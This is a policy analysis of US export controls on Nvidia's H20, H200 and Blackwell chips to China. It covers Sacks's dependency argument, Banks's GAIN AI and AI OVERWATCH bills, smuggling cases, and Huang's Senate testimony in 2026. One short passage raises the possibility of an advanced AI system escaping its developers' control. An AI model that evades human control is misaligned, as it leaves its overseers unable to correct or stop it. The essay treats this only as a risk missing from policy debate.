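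Beijing's behaviour gives this argument some support. According to ITIF, the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, after Washington had allowed sales of the H20. It would have had little reason to do so if American chips only strengthened China. It seems to have accepted worse chips for a time so that its own industry would have customers, which is what Sacks hoped to prevent.

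But the plan to make China dependent on American chips could work only if China allowed its companies to buy them. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks acknowledged, citing news reports, that "they're rejecting our chips." Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that he seemed unsure whether the approach would work. He thought Chinese officials had figured out the US strategy and were protecting Huawei.

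"Lagging" can also describe chips of very different capability. Sacks used much the same argument for the H200 as for the far weaker H20. The administration justified the H200 decision partly on the grounds that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest. By that standard, Blackwell chips would also become exportable as newer ones replaced them.

Sacks no longer holds the post he held when he made this case. In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, as the new White House AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). A month earlier, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* had still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. The policy remained in place after the change, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

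### The replies

Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia during his first term, told the House hearing in January that the idea of holding back Chinese chipmakers by selling to China was a "fantasy". He said the H200 would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" in areas including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones, biological warfare, and intelligence and influence operations. He asked Congress for guardrails to prevent the administration from repeating the mistake.

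Moolenaar's House committee on the Chinese Communist Party challenged the factual basis of the decision in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The letter cited reports that White House officials had been swayed by a Huawei system, CloudMatrix 384, which they judged to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system built from Blackwell chips. The officials had reportedly also considered estimates of how many chips Huawei could make. If Huawei was already close to Nvidia, selling China an older Nvidia chip would give away little.

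The comparison is less favourable to Huawei than it sounds, because Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to build a system of similar performance. CloudMatrix links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while the NVL72 has 72 of Nvidia's. ITIF replies that customers buy whole systems, and that Huawei is good at connecting large numbers of weaker chips. That is a fair point about a single system, but Huawei would have to make enormous numbers of chips to supply a country's data centres this way.

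Banks argued that American customers should come before "our biggest enemy", and that China would "lie, steal, and cheat" to win the AI race. He did not answer in detail the claims about CUDA or Huawei's revenue. Warren came closer to answering them in May 2026, when she and Banks introduced their next bill. She said that selling advanced chips to China was "bad in the short run and worse in the long run", because the country had previously used American technology to build up its own industries.

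Both sides could be partly right. A Chinese company that trains its models on H200s gets better models now, and its programmers also keep using CUDA. Sacks gave more weight to who would control the chip industry in later years, while his critics focused more on what China could do with the chips in the meantime. Sacks's own estimate of the American lead in AI makes the near-term concern hard to dismiss. The Lexington Institute, which supported the sales, put American chips one to two years ahead of China's, but cited Sacks's estimate that the lead in generative AI was only about six months. If so, chips are the larger of the two American advantages, and the H200 sales reduce it.

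### Chinese production, demand and H200 sales

Estimates of Chinese production support the critics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the H200 about 30 per cent ahead of the Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip, and noted that Huawei itself did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. After adjusting for performance, American companies were forecast to make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. Huawei may have done better since these forecasts were made in December 2025, but they suggest that most H200s sold in China would add to the country's supply of chips rather than replace Huawei's.

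ITIF disagreed that China was short of computing power. It said China had about a quarter of the world's capacity, against 44 per cent for the United States, and had a surplus after a surge of data-centre building. Yet it also wrote of "strong demand for H200 chips among Chinese companies", which suggests that they wanted more computing power than they had. Some of the surplus may consist of chips poorly suited to training large models. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has said that its lack of advanced American chips is the biggest obstacle to competing with American companies.

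By May 2026 Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. Up to this point, Sacks's remark that China was rejecting the chips looked right.

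Sales then rose quickly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then its interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

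The halt is poor evidence about Chinese demand. Nvidia announced it days after Huang's resignation, amid scrutiny of chips reaching China through other countries. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a Chinese business report, described the new management as markedly more cautious about China. Sales in the preceding months suggest that Chinese companies want the chips when both governments let them buy. Beijing can admit enough H200s to help its AI developers, as Pottinger feared, and still reserve most of the market for Huawei, which would prevent much of the dependence that Sacks wanted.

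The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research has proved the weakest. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, so the licensed sales to China made up about two per cent. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, nearly twelve times its revenue from those sales. A fully open Chinese market would be worth far more, but a company that can return that much cash is not holding back research for lack of Chinese customers.

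None of this shows whether selling slows Huawei over several years. Nvidia made substantial licensed sales for only one quarter, which is too short a time to prove either side right.

### Chips in a "second cold war"

Banks set out his wider view on 24 March 2026 at the Hill and Valley Forum, an annual meeting in Washington on technology and national security. He appeared with Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir. In remarks his office published as *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026), he linked the AI race to a "second cold war" and said the United States could not let China win.

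Banks spoke of chips rather than compute, the processing power they provide, but he treated that power much as governments treat oil in wartime, as a limited supply that Americans should get first and the enemy should get as little of as possible. He presented export controls as a way to achieve both aims, and he called the contest "a moral fight" as well as a technological one. He also took care to present Trump as an ally, saying that the White House understood the race "more than ever before" and tracing the GAIN AI Act to the administration's AI plan.

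Banks proposed a milder remedy than this language suggests. During the first Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc whether or not Western buyers had enough of it. The GAIN AI Act would have let China buy chips that Americans did not need, if BIS agreed. Banks nonetheless called it "the best path forward" for stronger controls, and Bloomberg Law described his message as a demand that Congress pass stricter limits. But he also wanted Congress to codify the parts of his bill that Commerce had used in the H200 rule, which allows sales to China.

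The dangers he named all come from China gaining the lead. At the forum he spoke mostly about the economy, and warned that China could dominate Americans' future and deprive their children of the jobs they would need. When he introduced his next bill that spring, he said the winner of the race would "determine the future of global military superiority". In its announcement, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) also raised surveillance, saying that American chips should not power the Chinese Communist Party's "military and surveillance apparatus".

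None of these statements mentions the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, whichever country built them. Nor do they repeat the proposal for a global AI treaty that Banks had backed in 2020. Keeping chips from China directly addresses the military and economic dangers he describes, but it would do much less about an American system that its developers could not control.

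## Smuggling, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Nvidia hearing, March to December 2026

On 24 March 2026, the day he welcomed parts of the H200 rule at the Hill and Valley Forum, Banks also called for a halt to licensed sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026) describes a letter in which he and Warren had asked Lutnick to have BIS pause and review every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China or to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore.

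The Justice Department had just indicted three people linked to Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, including a co-founder. The American company builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that the three sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that posed as the real user, then had the servers repacked and sent to China. They also said the group set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

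The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors said that at least $510 million worth of those servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Accounts of the case give both figures. Banks and Warren used the $510 million figure, which is the safer measure of what the indictment says reached China.

The senators argued that if Nvidia could not stop customers elsewhere from diverting chips, it was "extremely implausible" that it could police chips shipped directly to China. That doesn't quite follow, because prosecutors accused people at one of Nvidia's customers, not Nvidia itself, and a licensed sale at least has a named Chinese buyer. The letter was more convincing in its objection that BIS relied on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. Huang had said in 2025, while lobbying against restrictions, that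 there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

In June, Banks joined Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, in a letter about contract chipmakers, companies such as TSMC that make chips for others to sell. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips may design its own and order them from a foreign factory under another company's name. Huawei seems to have obtained TSMC-made parts for an AI processor this way before 2025.

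### What S. 4456 would require

Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April with Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto and Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. The GAIN AI Act gave American buyers priority. The new bill instead sorts chips by computing power and denies China the most powerful ones even if no American buyer wants them. Mast's House bill of the same name already had two tiers by January, with the H200 in the lower one, according to Lawfare.

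The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists five countries of concern: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add others from an existing embargo list. Like S. 3150, the bill would cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

The lower tier covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Like the first text of the GAIN AI Act, it also covers chips that meet a memory-bandwidth threshold low enough to include the H20. The upper tier starts at 21,000, so the H200, at about 15,800, is in the lower tier and the B200, at about 36,000, is in the upper one. The upper tier also includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800 or more, along with some weaker ones.

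That date would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China between the H20 and the H200. The fixed thresholds also counter Sacks's case for selling "lagging" chips, because Blackwell would stay in the upper tier however old it got, unless BIS changed the thresholds. BIS could do that only with an interagency committee's approval, and not until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy report.

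BIS would have to refuse every licence for an upper-tier chip. For a lower-tier chip it could grant individual licences but no general ones, and it would have to send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. That becomes 60 days for applications sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break. BIS would also have to certify that:

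- the buyer does not and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly, and has not done so before;
- the sale will not harm the American defence industrial base, including the supply of chips and memory to American buyers;
- it will not reduce the American advantage in total installed computing power;
- it will not harm national security.

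FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that endorsed the bill, stressed the supply condition and said American companies should not have to wait behind customers in countries of concern. The supply condition is what remains of the GAIN AI Act's priority rule, but it relies on an official's judgement instead of an offer to American buyers. The condition on computing power is potentially much stricter. Every H200 installed in China adds to China's total, so a literal reading could rule out every sale. But the same officials who approved nearly 880,000 chips under the January rule would decide whether a sale qualifies.

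The bill would give Congress time to object to a licence, but it creates no special procedure for blocking one. Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

Two clauses would have the largest immediate effect. One would cancel all existing licences for covered chips to companies from countries of concern. The other would require BIS to refuse any new application within one business day, until 14 days after Congress receives the strategy report. The bill sets no deadline for that report, so a complete ban could last weeks or years, depending on how quickly officials wrote it. Among other things, they would have to determine whether China would make fewer of its own chips if it could buy American ones, which Sacks and his critics dispute.

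### An H200 order and a Blackwell order

In July, Banks got a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's 2027 NDAA. His office had said in May, in *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), that the most capable chips would not reach adversaries "under any circumstances". Its July announcement described an 18-month ban. Under the revised certification requirements, Commerce would have to certify that a sale would not undermine American supply, divert global manufacturing capacity, violate existing controls on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access.

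Remote access lets a Chinese developer use a chip without importing it, by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. Faisal (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that McCormick backed the defence bill's language on remote access.

| | January 2026 rule | S. 4456 as introduced | Version in the defence bill |
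|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese order for H200s | BIS decides case by case | BIS refuses until after the strategy report, then may approve with certifications and notice to Congress | BIS may approve with an individual licence, certifications and a 30-day review by Congress |
| Chinese order for Blackwells | BIS presumes it will refuse | BIS must refuse, with no end date | BIS must refuse for at least 18 months |

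S. 4456 would immediately cancel BIS's approval of 75,000 chips for Alibaba. The company could apply again after the strategy report, but under the bill's wording, to approve the application Commerce would have to state that the government had no information linking Alibaba to Chinese military capabilities. Commerce could not honestly say that, because the Pentagon has already made such a link.

Under the July terms, as Banks's office summarised them, Commerce would instead certify that the sale complied with existing controls. BIS has already decided once that it does. Alibaba would therefore have a reasonable chance of getting its H200s if Commerce was also satisfied about supply and remote access and Congress did not intervene within 30 days.

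Either version would require BIS to refuse if Alibaba ordered Blackwells, but the two differ in what happens later. If Trump signed the defence bill around the end of 2026, an 18-month ban would expire in mid-2028, about half a year before his term ends. BIS could still refuse after that, but the law would no longer require it to.

On 12 November, the week Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Banks said, "None of our chips should be sold to China." Both versions of his bill, however, would let BIS license H200s. Banks has consistently presented the bill as Trump's own policy, and in July his office said it would "reinforce" that policy and write the controls in the H200 rule into law. That description is accurate for Blackwell, which Trump had kept off the market in China, but much less accurate for S. 4456 as a whole, which would cancel licences that Trump's Commerce Department had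 granted. Neither of Banks's announcements mentioned the cancellation clause.

Banks may see the bill as the most that Congress will pass and a president of his own party will sign. That would explain why the bill's text differs from his November statement, but someone who heard only the statement would expect a far stricter law.

### Huang before the Banking Committee

Huang was back in charge of Nvidia by 3 December, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the hearing's subject as oversight of export controls. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly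 suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, though he testified that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset.

Banks asked about Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. He said the company had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town to lobby against my bill", then asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reported that Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. That left Nvidia's position on the new bill unclear. If Nvidia now supported such limits, the change was recent. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) had reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill.

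Huang did defend selling older chips. He told Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, that older generations of American technology should compete abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable".

That evening Banks went further than he had at the hearing, telling CNN that there were "inconsistencies" in the testimony and a "good chance" that Huang had lied to the Senate (Parks, 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*). He also accused Huang of dismissing warnings about national security in an interview with PBS News (*Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026).

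Two days later Banks gave an example. Huang had said in his prepared testimony that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks said this contradicted everything Huang had told senators in private. Nobody outside those meetings can check Banks's claim, and Huang's statement about his own foresight is hard to disprove.

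Huang's statements on smuggling give Banks a stronger case. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but at the hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He was therefore wrong in 2025, or at least too confident, but he lied only if he knew better at the time. Nick Patience, a technology analyst who watched the whole hearing, noted that Huang repeatedly could not recall when he learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's own list of companies not to supply. Documents showing when he learned this would be far better evidence than his demeanour. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

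### Whether controls can be enforced

Huang planned to tell the senators that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to anyone who diverted them, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). He placed the smuggling later in the supply chain, after Nvidia's customers have built its chips into computers and sold them to data centres and cloud companies. When Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

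He is right that this is difficult, and the Supermicro indictment describes such a chain. But the difficulty also weakens the case for licensed sales. If Nvidia often can't tell who is using its chips in Singapore, it will struggle to check that Chinese buyers obey the January rule's ban on military use.

Despite the known smuggling, export controls probably still keep Chinese companies from getting many more chips, because buying through front companies is slow and risky. Even if all $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case had reached China, they would be worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales there in one quarter of 2026. At $30,000 each, the chips that BIS had approved by May would cost about $26 billion, roughly ten times as much. However, Supermicro is only one case, nobody has a reliable total for the rest, and smugglers may also be moving chips more powerful than the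 H200.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would do little directly to stop smugglers, since they don't apply for licences. The Chip Security Act, another measure proposed for the defence bill, would address smuggling more directly by having Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has also announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help identify and locate chips. The company is also hiring a chief compliance officer.

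Patience said the software tracks more than 100,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $3 billion, a small fraction of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. Huang also acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the software. A law requiring tracking would reach more of them, though smugglers who can fool an inspector with dummy servers will presumably try to evade the software too.

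The evidence of smuggling therefore supports tracking, and limits on remote access, more directly than it supports a ban on licensing Blackwells. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wanted Congress to leave chip limits out of the defence bill, warning in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that they could harm the American chip industry. That is a weak reason to reject a Blackwell ban, because Nvidia already sells no Blackwells to China under licence. It is a stronger objection to tracking and remote-access rules, which would affect customers in many other countries.

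Scissors and Wong (2026) took the opposite view in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They wrote that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Their argument applies most clearly to remote access, where a Chinese company may use a Blackwell chip without anyone smuggling it.

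### The Reagan survey and the defence bill in December

On 5 December, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, Banks said that "over 60 per cent of Americans" believed the United States should not send its highest-end chips to China. The Ronald Reagan Institute's survey, published two days earlier, found a lower figure. IANS reported that 57 per cent supported strict government limits on sales of the most advanced chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them.

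He seems to have taken his number from another question, in which 64 per cent said chip trade policy should give priority to preventing China from gaining a military advantage in AI, and 24 per cent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. Banks overstated support by a few points but was right that a majority agreed with him. The question on limits concerned only the most advanced chips, so the result supports his bill more than his call to sell China no AI chips at all.

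The bill's prospects had improved quickly since the autumn. By mid-October, the House had passed its NDAA, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures that could be included in the final text. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

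According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one needed because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened it to let companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML service restricted machines there with American permission. The GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier because House leaders would not accept it, so their agreement removed Banks's main obstacle. Congress had not yet passed the package when Banks spoke on 5 December, and he was still urging the Senate to do so. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

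The White House has not publicly committed to the bill. Its spokesman, Matthew Middleton, told Mollman and Feldman that the administration had been "very consistent" that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators and "not Chinese shell companies". That position is compatible with banning Blackwell sales but allowing H200 sales. Trump may also have less freedom to resist than in 2025. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested he might have no choice but to bargain.
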